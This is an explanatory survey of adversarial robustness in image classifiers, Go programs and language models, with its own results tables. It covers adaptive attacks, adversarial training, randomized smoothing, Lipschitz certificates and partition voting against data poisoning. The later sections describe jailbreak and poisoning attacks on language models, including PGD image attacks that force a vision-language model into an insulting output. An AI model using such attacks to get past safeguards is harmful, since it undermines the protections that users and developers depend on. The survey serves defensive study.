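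Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. A tiny change to the input usually makes no difference to the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The damaging alterations still exist, but PGD can't find them. An attacker who knows about the rounding can run the image through it as usual, then calculate the gradient as if the rounding had left the image unchanged. The resulting direction is approximate but often good enough. If a defence adds randomness instead, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.

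The public leaderboard RobustBench lists four defences from 2019 and 2020 that classify between 89% and 94% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. But at a perturbation limit of 8/255, their robust accuracy ranges from 0% to 1.35%.

### A standard test

Before the RobustBench leaderboard, each paper tended to test its defence with its own choice of attack and settings, and a poor choice made the defence look strong. The paper that introduced the leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020), notes a similar weakness in tests of new attacks, which researchers kept trying on the same few public models, so some attacks may have become tuned to those models.

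RobustBench relies on *AutoAttack*, a fixed set of four attacks that the tester does not need to tune. Some are improved versions of PGD, which follow the gradient. Another queries the model and uses only its outputs, so hiding the gradient does not stop it. An image counts toward the model's score only if the model withstands all four attacks on it.

The leaderboard also requires that a model have usable gradients, not behave randomly and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules exclude, for example, defences that use an image generator to clean each input before classification. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, point out that this cleaning is slow and that adaptive attacks have exploited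 its reliance on randomness.

AutoAttack is the same for every model rather than adapted to each one, so a developer could end up designing a defence that happens to beat it. RobustBench therefore invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks and publishes the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. These attacks have changed which models rank highest. MeanSparse, which modifies the internal signals of an already trained model, seemed to raise the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 classifier from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack using the same trick as the one against rounding reduced it to 73.10%, slightly below the accuracy without MeanSparse.

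The table gives results under AutoAttack. The ImageNet row comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) and covers a random sample of 1,000 images. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual limit is 4/255.

| Model | Test and attack limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
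| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training with 50 million generated images (2023) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' largest model, with 300 million generated images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Swin-L, adversarial training | ImageNet, 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Even the best CIFAR-10 model in the table misclassifies about one image in four under attack, while ordinary classifiers label nearly all CIFAR-10 images correctly when there is no attack.

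### What size and generated images add

Much of the progress since 2017 has come from more data. Adversarial training suffers badly from *robust overfitting*, in which the model keeps improving on its training images while its robustness on new images gets worse. The CIFAR-10 dataset has only 50,000 training images, so developers now add millions more generated by *diffusion models*, which learn to turn noise into pictures by gradually removing the noise. Huang and colleagues call this arguably the most effective remedy so far.

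Bartoldson and colleagues trained classifiers with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, then fitted formulas that predict robustness from model size, data size and image quality. The formulas indicated that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A model with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about one percentage point higher.

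Robust accuracy at 8/255 is forecast to level off at around 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the computation behind the paper's best model. 25,000 top-end chips would need about 3,000 years to do this. The estimate assumes 2024 training methods, and a more efficient method would change it.

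To investigate why the curve would level off at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 altered test images that fooled their best model. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. Assuming people would have recognised every image the model got right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, very near the predicted ceiling.

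Three raters from the team that built the model provide only weak evidence about human vision, and CIFAR-10 images are blurry even before they are altered. But the raters were about 25 percentage points less accurate on the altered images than on the originals, so blur does not explain the whole effect. A perfect score on this test would therefore not be desirable, because some of the "correct" labels no longer fit the images. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%, though most of its errors are still real errors.

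Huang and colleagues use the image generator in another way. As a diffusion model removes noise, it forms internal representations of what a picture contains. They freeze such a model and add a loss term that encourages the classifier's representation of the attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's representation of a slightly noisy version of the original. They report consistent gains in clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on top of the gains from generated images. The diffusion model is only needed during training, so the finished classifier is no slower.

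On ImageNet, the four adversarially trained models that Reznik and colleagues tested range from 42.2% robust accuracy with 44.5 million parameters to 62.3% with 196.5 million, at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The models also differ in architecture and training schedule, so size explains only part of the gap. The largest single jump came from web-scale data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a very large model trained on a billion web images beat the previous ImageNet record for robustness to per-pixel attacks by 11.4 percentage points. Collecting images from the web gives up some of the control over training data that this defence otherwise assumes.

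### The price in ordinary accuracy

The simple cat-and-dog classifier also shows why robustness can reduce accuracy. Suppose all its weights are 0.01, and each input averages 0.01 above some midpoint in cat pictures and 0.01 below it in dog pictures. If a picture with every input at the midpoint scores zero, the average cat picture scores about 0.31 and the average dog picture about −0.31. Each input is weak evidence, but all 3,072 together are useful. An attacker who can move each input by 0.031, about three times the difference the model relies on, can take the average cat picture from 0.31 to −0.66. Training on worst cases pushes the model to disregard such weak evidence and depend on a few large differences, even though the weak evidence would help it classify pictures that nobody has altered.

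Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but seldom compare it with an ordinary model's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. In three of the four groups of models, the attacker can change each pixel only by a limited amount. The table shows how far these groups' clean accuracy falls below that of ordinary models on average, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

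| Test and attack limit | Robust models | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

A developer who chooses a robust model gives up the best ordinary model available, so the larger gap is the practical one. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5% of images and the average robust model 12.5%, or 25 times as many. Part of that difference arises because the best ordinary models also have better designs. The gap in the last column better estimates the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. The estimate is rough because Bunzel had to substitute a related design for about half the models. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points, while the CIFAR-10 gap rises slightly to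 7.9.

These averages include many old models, and newer ones do better. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary one by 5.9 points on average. On ImageNet, the top ten still trail by 13.1 points.

Combining two classifiers can further reduce the clean accuracy lost to robust training. MixedNUTS, an entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, mixes the outputs of an ordinary model and a robust one, so it has to run two networks for every image. Its clean accuracy is 95.19%, 1.5 points higher than the leading single model's, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 69.71%, 4 points lower.

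### Attacks outside the training

Real attackers do not have to stay within the training limit of 8 on changes to each colour value. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but it changes colour values by 255 along the edge of a black object on a white background.

The 3.3% worst-case result that Dai and colleagues cite comes from *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included limited pixel changes and shifts in position and colour. Average robustness had improved over earlier defences, but every model did worse than random guessing against the attack that worked best on it.

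Larger ordinary models do offer some protection against visible alterations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks covered pictures with semi-transparent geometric patterns, pasted in objects, added blur and other corruptions, or swapped photographs for drawings and other renditions. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images corresponds to a drop of only about 13 points. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. Careful selection of the data seemed to matter more than quantity, as some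 models trained on smaller, curated collections beat others trained on far more images.

The success rates in that study are not comparable with AutoAttack's. The testers applied ready-made alterations instead of searching for the worst change to each image, so an attacker who did search would succeed more often.

In a second experiment, Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a standard classifier on images covered with the geometric patterns. The copies became robust to patterns of different shapes, but not to patterns in new colours. Six human volunteers, by comparison, scored above 93% even with the densest pattern the team showed them.

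Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers draw category boundaries where people do. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed. For example, one model labeled a picture a lion and the other labeled it a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four models matched people's answers about half the time, whereas the majority answer from other people matched them about 86% of the time.

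The 50% figure is weaker evidence against the two models than it seems, because they always disagree. Whichever label a person picks, one model is right and the other wrong, so the average has to be 50%. A fairer test uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, so robust training has brought the models only part of the way to human judgement.

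### Nine rounds against a Go program

If training on one attack protects only against that attack, a developer might repeatedly find a new attack and train on it until none are left. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. They chose Go because it should be an easy case. KataGo plays far better than any human, an opponent can only make legal moves, and playing well in general does not inherently conflict with playing well against a hostile opponent.

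In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture groups of the opponent's stones by completely surrounding them. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses each move with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The length of the search is measured in *visits*, and about 64 visits per move are enough for superhuman play.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the attack. A second program, the adversary, trained by playing thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network but not see its parameters. The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and then to surround the ring. KataGo does not respond to the threat until it is too late, whereas a human would capture the small group first. The adversary otherwise plays so badly that amateurs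 beat it, and one of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand.

Tseng and colleagues examined three defences. KataGo's developer had begun the first in December 2022, by starting a small share of training games from hand-written positions that contained such rings. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary, but new adversaries still beat it. One found a completely different weakness, in which KataGo gives up two stones for nothing, and won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits.

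The second defence was the full arms race, which ran for nine rounds. In each round, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo with the latest adversary as its opponent in 18% of games, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained with, at 256 visits. For the main test, they used an opponent from outside the sequence, taking an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to use rings, and training it against only the final KataGo.

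The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which detects local patterns, with a *transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

| KataGo version | Adversary | Adversary's training computation, relative to KataGo's | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| Undefended, 2022 | Original | 10% | 10 million | 72% |
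| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | New | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth in the sequence | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | From outside the sequence | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | From outside the sequence | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | New | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary from outside the sequence rediscovered the ring in a slightly different shape. People find the variants similar and equally easy to stop, but KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings rather than the general pattern. The transformer also failed, which suggests that the type of network is not the cause, although its adversary had far more computation relative to its target than the others did. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, because a program that only plays itself may never explore the positions in which it is weak.

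After the nine rounds, the final KataGo, playing with 4,096 visits, lost only 4% of its games to the outside adversary. The undefended version would have fared worse against the original adversary. The defense also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. When both versions used 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 version won 66% of its games against the defended one. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

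That last figure helps explain why the attacker has the advantage. A developer has to run a new search in every round and cannot know how many rounds remain, while an attacker needs to find one more variant. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of generating varied attacks, or defences that keep updating while under attack, the second of which moves from robustness towards resilience.

### More computation at the time of use

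A defender can also gain by computing longer before each answer. More search almost eliminated KataGo's losses to one adversary, but 16 times as much search only reduced its losses to the ninth adversary in the sequence from 59% to 42%.

Models that combine vision and language show a similar pattern. Zaremba and colleagues (2025) found that letting a language model reason for longer made many text attacks less successful but helped less against altered images. On one set of these images, the most reasoning they tried lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%.

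McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra computation helps a model apply an instruction such as "ignore the text in the image", but that a model can't follow instructions about an altered image it completely misinterprets. On their account, the model would need adversarial training before the extra computation could help.

The test used three related models with little, moderate and extensive adversarial training. An attacker used PGD, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, to make each model produce an insulting refusal instead of describing a picture. The test measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model assigns the insult a lower probability. For the extensively trained model, the loss after 300 attack steps was 12.4 without a cautionary instruction in the prompt and 21.1 with one. The instruction made almost no difference to the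 moderately trained model, and the attack succeeded on the model with little training. Each figure averages only two runs, and a higher loss is not the same as a lower attack success rate, but the difference between the models is large.

The same team then worked with InternVL 3.5, a publicly available reasoning model that had gained little from longer reasoning about attacked images. After they gave only its image-reading component a light round of adversarial training, longer reasoning made the model significantly more robust, though each answer required more computation.

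## Classifiers with guarantees from majority votes

Unlike a test with attacks, a certificate guarantees that no alteration within a stated limit will change a single given prediction. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model gets right with a certificate for that limit. As *LiST* (2026) notes, a model's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy measured with attacks.

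Many certificates rely on a majority vote. If 100 people vote 80 to 20, someone who can switch 29 votes can't change the result, but if they vote 52 to 48, switching three is enough. To get such a guarantee for a classifier, a designer has to create a vote and prove a limit on how many votes an attacker can switch. *Randomized smoothing* counts a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input as votes, which protects against changes to that input. *Partition voting* counts the predictions of models trained on separate parts of the data, which protects against data poisoning.

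### Voting on noisy copies

With randomized smoothing, the developer controls the training, and the attacker alters the inputs to the finished model. The attacker may know the model and the method but has to choose the alteration before the defender draws the noise. The alteration is usually limited in overall size rather than in how much it changes each colour value. Its size is the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 1 could change one value by the full range of 255 levels, 100 values by about 25 levels each, or 1,000 values by about 8 levels each.

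The method works with any classifier, called the *base classifier*:

1. Make a copy of the input and add a separate random number to every colour value. The numbers come from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Have the base classifier label the noisy copy.
3. Repeat with fresh noise, often thousands of times.
4. Output the label with the most votes, or abstain if its lead could be due to chance.

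Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest one possible. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. The vote then has the same winner for every input within a distance R of the original:

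R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to its z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the winner gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up gets 10%. Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. An attacker within that limit could change 1,000 colour values by about 5 levels each without changing the result. If the vote were 99% to 1%, R would be 1.16. More noise also increases R if the votes stay the same, but it usually changes the votes because the base classifier is less accurate on very noisy pictures.

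The guarantee is useful even when the picture was altered before it arrived. If the defender certifies a radius of 0.64 around the altered picture, and the original lies within that radius, the original would have received the same label.

### Why the radius holds

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the picture. When the attacker changes the picture by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ. The noise is much larger than this change. On a CIFAR-10 picture with σ = 0.5, the noise typically has a size of about 28, while the largest change the certificate allows is 0.64. The old and new clouds therefore overlap, and the attacker can't change all the votes at once.

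To find out how many votes could move, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier, knowing only that it gives label A to 90% of the original cloud. Label A loses the most votes if the classifier gives it to the points that become rarest, relative to before, when the cloud moves. With Gaussian noise, how much rarer a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of δ, so the worst-case boundary between A and the other label is flat and at right angles to δ. It lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre of the original cloud, which puts 90% of that cloud on A's side.

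An attacker who moves the picture straight towards this boundary reduces A's share of the votes to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the size of the change. A change of 0.3 reduces the share from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where A loses its majority. A's share can't fall faster than this for any base classifier that starts at 90%.

The proof assumes nothing about how the base classifier works, so it covers networks too large and complicated to analyse directly. This also limits the guarantee, because for any change bigger than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer. A larger guarantee would need more information about the network. Real networks often do better than this worst case. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with a version of PGD, they found adversarial examples only beyond the certified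 radius, and the attack sometimes failed even at 1.5 times that radius.

### What the sampling costs

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and another 100,000 to count its votes. From the count they calculated a lower limit for pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and assumed all the remaining votes went to the runner-up.

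With σ = 0.5 and 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the lower limit is 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63. The same share from only 100 votes lowers the limit to about 0.775 and the radius to 0.38. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 certifies a radius of only about 1.9, because the sample can't rule out a rare dissenting vote.

Certifying one image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. It proposes training a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, then calibrating the predictions once so that the radii still hold with high probability.

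A defender who only needs a label can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of pictures, a share that fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can use a change slightly smaller than R to make the vote so close that the classifier usually abstains, which could be enough if the attacker only wants to stop a system from working.

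### Removing the noise before the vote

An ordinary classifier is trained on few pictures as noisy as these, so its votes are often wrong. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy pictures, which improved the votes but lowered accuracy on clean pictures. Their best ImageNet model for a radius of 0.5 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. The best model for a radius of 3 had 44% and 12%.

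Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, left the classifier as it was and cleaned the pictures with a diffusion model. Such a model trains on mixtures of the form √α × picture + √(1 − α) × noise, with a different α for each stage of the process. The defender picks the stage at which (1 − α)/α equals σ². For σ = 0.5, α is 0.8. The defender multiplies the noisy picture by √0.8, has the diffusion model estimate the clean picture, and passes the estimate to the classifier. (The diffusion model uses colour values from −1 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halved the resulting radius to express it on the usual scale.)

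The radius formula still applies, because the diffusion model and the classifier together are just another base classifier.

Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which was faster and gave more accurate labels. They argue that the first step already has all the available information about the original picture, and that further steps add invented details that can mislead the classifier.

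Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose to 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1.0, without any new training. At a radius of 3 it was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Running a large image generator on every copy is also slow. At the reported 1.5 seconds per ImageNet picture, one chip would need more than four hours to process the 10,000 copies used for one certificate.

Later research has kept the diffusion model and improved the classifier's training or the choice of σ. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the cleaned pictures differ from real ones because the diffusion model misestimates the noise, and that the difference grows with σ. Using an idea from adversarial training, they searched for the noise that, after cleaning, most increased the classifier's error on each training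 picture, and then trained the classifier on the cleaned result. They report the highest certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for alterations limited by overall size. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses a diffusion model, but varies σ from picture to picture.

### Certificates from a single pass

A developer can avoid sampling altogether by building a network whose outputs can't change quickly. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most L times that amount. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this produces a certificate. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. If the scores together form an L-Lipschitz function, no change smaller than

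(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

can alter the prediction. The √2 is there because the attacker can lower one score while raising the other. With L = 1 and scores of 2.1 and 1.4, the certified radius is 0.7/1.41, or about 0.5. It takes one pass through the network and involves no chance.

Randomized smoothing works for much the same reason. The noise makes Φ⁻¹ of each label's vote share (1/σ)-Lipschitz, whatever the base classifier does.

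Almost every ordinary image classifier is L-Lipschitz for some L, but the known bounds on L are too large to be useful. The simplest bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a change. If each of 20 layers could double a change, the bound would be about a million. Brau and colleagues give an example in which a standard network's top score for a CIFAR-10 picture leads by 10.2, yet a change of size 0.07 to the picture eliminates the lead. Designers therefore build every layer to be 1-Lipschitz, often with *orthogonal matrices*, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They also train the network to widen the gap between the top two scores, since otherwise the certificates would be valid but cover only tiny changes.

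Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that most of these networks stayed small. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) made each training step a small rotation, which takes little computation to approximate and leaves the matrix nearly orthogonal. They corrected the accumulated error after each pass through the data. They also replaced the usual pattern-detecting layers with horizontal and vertical shifts, which move the network's internal signals without stretching them. These changes let them train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

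The table compares their results with smoothing and with BRONet, a 2025 network that also needs no sampling. The radii 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42 correspond to 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which researchers normally use for such networks.

| Test | Method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing with a diffusion model (2022) | 0.25 | 91.2% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing with a diffusion model (2022) | 0.5 | 91.2% | 65.5% |
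| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025), no sampling | 0.28 | 87.2% | 67.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026), no sampling | 0.28 | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026), no sampling | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | BRONet (2025), no sampling | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026), no sampling | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing with a diffusion model (2022) | 1.0 | 77.1% | 54.3% |
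| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026), no sampling | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Smoothing is still well ahead on accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it certifies more images at a radius of 0.5 than LipNeXt does at 0.42, and on ImageNet it certifies more than twice as many at a radius of 1. Part of its lead may come from classifiers pretrained on other large image collections. The networks that need no sampling are faster, and their certificates are more certain. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that smoothing requires so much computation that most tests have been limited to 1,000 images or fewer.

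Some newer figures are much higher than these but aren't directly comparable, because they measure alterations differently. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, with a method almost ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. It measures an alteration by the sum of the absolute changes, so a radius of 0.5 allows the attacker much less than the same radius does in the table.

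A certificate without sampling still depends on the program that calculates it. Brau and colleagues report that other researchers found exploitable errors in the published code for one such method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples lay within that radius. A common shortcut for estimating L also approaches the true value from below. If the true L is 1.2 and the program stops at 1.0, every certified radius is 20% too large. LipNeXt's use of low-precision arithmetic to reduce the computation needed for training adds to this concern.

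### What a certified radius leaves out

These radii are small compared with the attacks in the previous section. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a change with an overall size of 1.74, more than three times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. For a standard ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, changes of 4/255 give an overall size of 6.1. A radius of 1 on ImageNet therefore guarantees protection against per-pixel attacks only if no colour value changes by more than about two-thirds of one level. Even so, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting the radius in this way can produce state-of-the-art certificates against these attacks.

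The one-pixel sideways shift from the previous section can be larger still. Shifting a single black-and-white edge 32 pixels long changes 96 colour values by the full range. The overall size of that change is 9.8, which no certificate in the table covers.

A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable. If the classifier confidently labels a cat as a dog, the certificate shows that it will give the same wrong label to every similar picture. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, which testers can identify because they have the right labels. Those labels aren't available when the system is in use, and a wrong prediction can have a large certified radius.

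### Voting among models trained on separate data

For data poisoning, the attacker's limit is a number of training examples. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, assume that the attacker can insert any examples, with any labels, or delete existing ones. The developer controls the computers and the training procedure:

1. Calculate a whole number from each training example, using nothing but the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. Divide this number by k, the number of parts, and use the remainder to choose the part. With k = 1,000, an image whose pixels add up to 391,207 goes into part 207.
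2. Sort each part into a fixed order and train one model on it, with fixed random settings, so that the same data always produce the same model.
3. Let all k models vote on each new input. If there is a tie, the class with the lower number wins.

An inserted or deleted example affects only one part, so it can change only one model's vote. For this to hold, the developer must assign each example to a part independently of the other examples. If the developer instead assigned examples to the parts in rotation, inserting one example at the beginning would move all the later ones to different parts and could change every model.

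Suppose 1,000 models vote on a picture, with 600 votes for "cat", 300 for "dog" and 100 for other classes. The attacker does best by turning cat votes into dog votes, because each change narrows the gap by two. After 149 changes "cat" still wins by 451 to 449, and after 150 the two classes tie at 450. The class with the lower number wins a tie, so the prediction tolerates 150 insertions or deletions if that class is "cat" and 149 if it is "dog". Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, and may affect two parts, so the prediction tolerates only 75 or 74 altered examples.

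Unlike the RONI defence for spam filters, this method doesn't need a pool of clean data. If the data already contain no more poisoned examples than the limit, the prediction is the same as it would have been without them. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the trigger wouldn't have worked on a model trained on clean data.

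The drawback is that each model is trained on very little data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions against which at least half of the test images had a correct, certified prediction.

| Data | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified insertions or deletions |
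|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On MNIST, 3,000 models trained on about 20 digits each were right only half the time, but their majority vote was right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10 is much harder to learn from a few examples. With its 50,000 training examples split into 50 parts, the vote gets 70% of clean images right, far below an ordinary classifier, and tolerates nine poisoned examples. The vote can tolerate at most half as many poisoned examples as there are models, so splitting the data into more parts allows wider margins in principle, but on CIFAR-10 it made the models so inaccurate that the margins shrank.

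The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels, as when a company collects its own pictures but pays outsiders to label them. Every model can then learn from all the pictures without using their labels, and use only the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, this version had 89.0% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels for at least half of the test images. The guarantee doesn't cover altered pictures, so the developer has to be right that the attacker can't change them.

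There may be little room to improve the general method of partition voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how many poisoned examples any defence can tolerate, based on how many clean examples are needed to learn the task. The paper shows that, if the conjecture is true, partition voting comes within a constant factor of this limit when it uses a learning method that makes the best use of few examples.

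Levine and Feizi assume that a single poisoned example can always flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand and combines the results into a guarantee for the whole vote. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partition voting to networks of linked items, where examples aren't independent. It assigns each link to a part according to the features of the two items it connects, so a poisoned link still affects only one model.

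### Certificates for language models

Neither kind of vote is easy to apply to large language models. A defender can make any point in a picture slightly brighter or darker, but text consists of separate symbols. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that Gaussian noise therefore doesn't apply to text, and that some of the text, such as the template around a user's message, has to stay intact for the application to work.

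SmoothLLM, a defence against prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and combines the responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds. In tests of two attacks, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, rather than dropping to zero. The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack fails with at least a certain probability, which is estimated from data. This is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends on new attacks behaving like the ones in the data. Cohen and colleagues' proof does not have this limitation, because it covers any alteration within the radius.

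Transformers are hard to certify in a single pass because *attention*, the mechanism language models use to relate words to one another, isn't L-Lipschitz for any L. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of other image classifiers.

Partition voting has made more progress in protecting language models against poisoned training data. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each token. A certificate for one token is valid only if the earlier tokens stay the same, since changing one of them can change everything after it. Guaranteeing the exact token is also often stricter than necessary, because a harmless answer can begin with either "You" or "To".

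Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish *stability*, where no token changes, from *validity*, where the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models give 50 votes to one token, 30 to a second and 5 to a harmful one, with the rest scattered. Ten switched votes could tie the top two tokens, so stability holds for at most nine switches. For the harmful token to win, the attacker has to switch 24 votes to pull both leaders below it.

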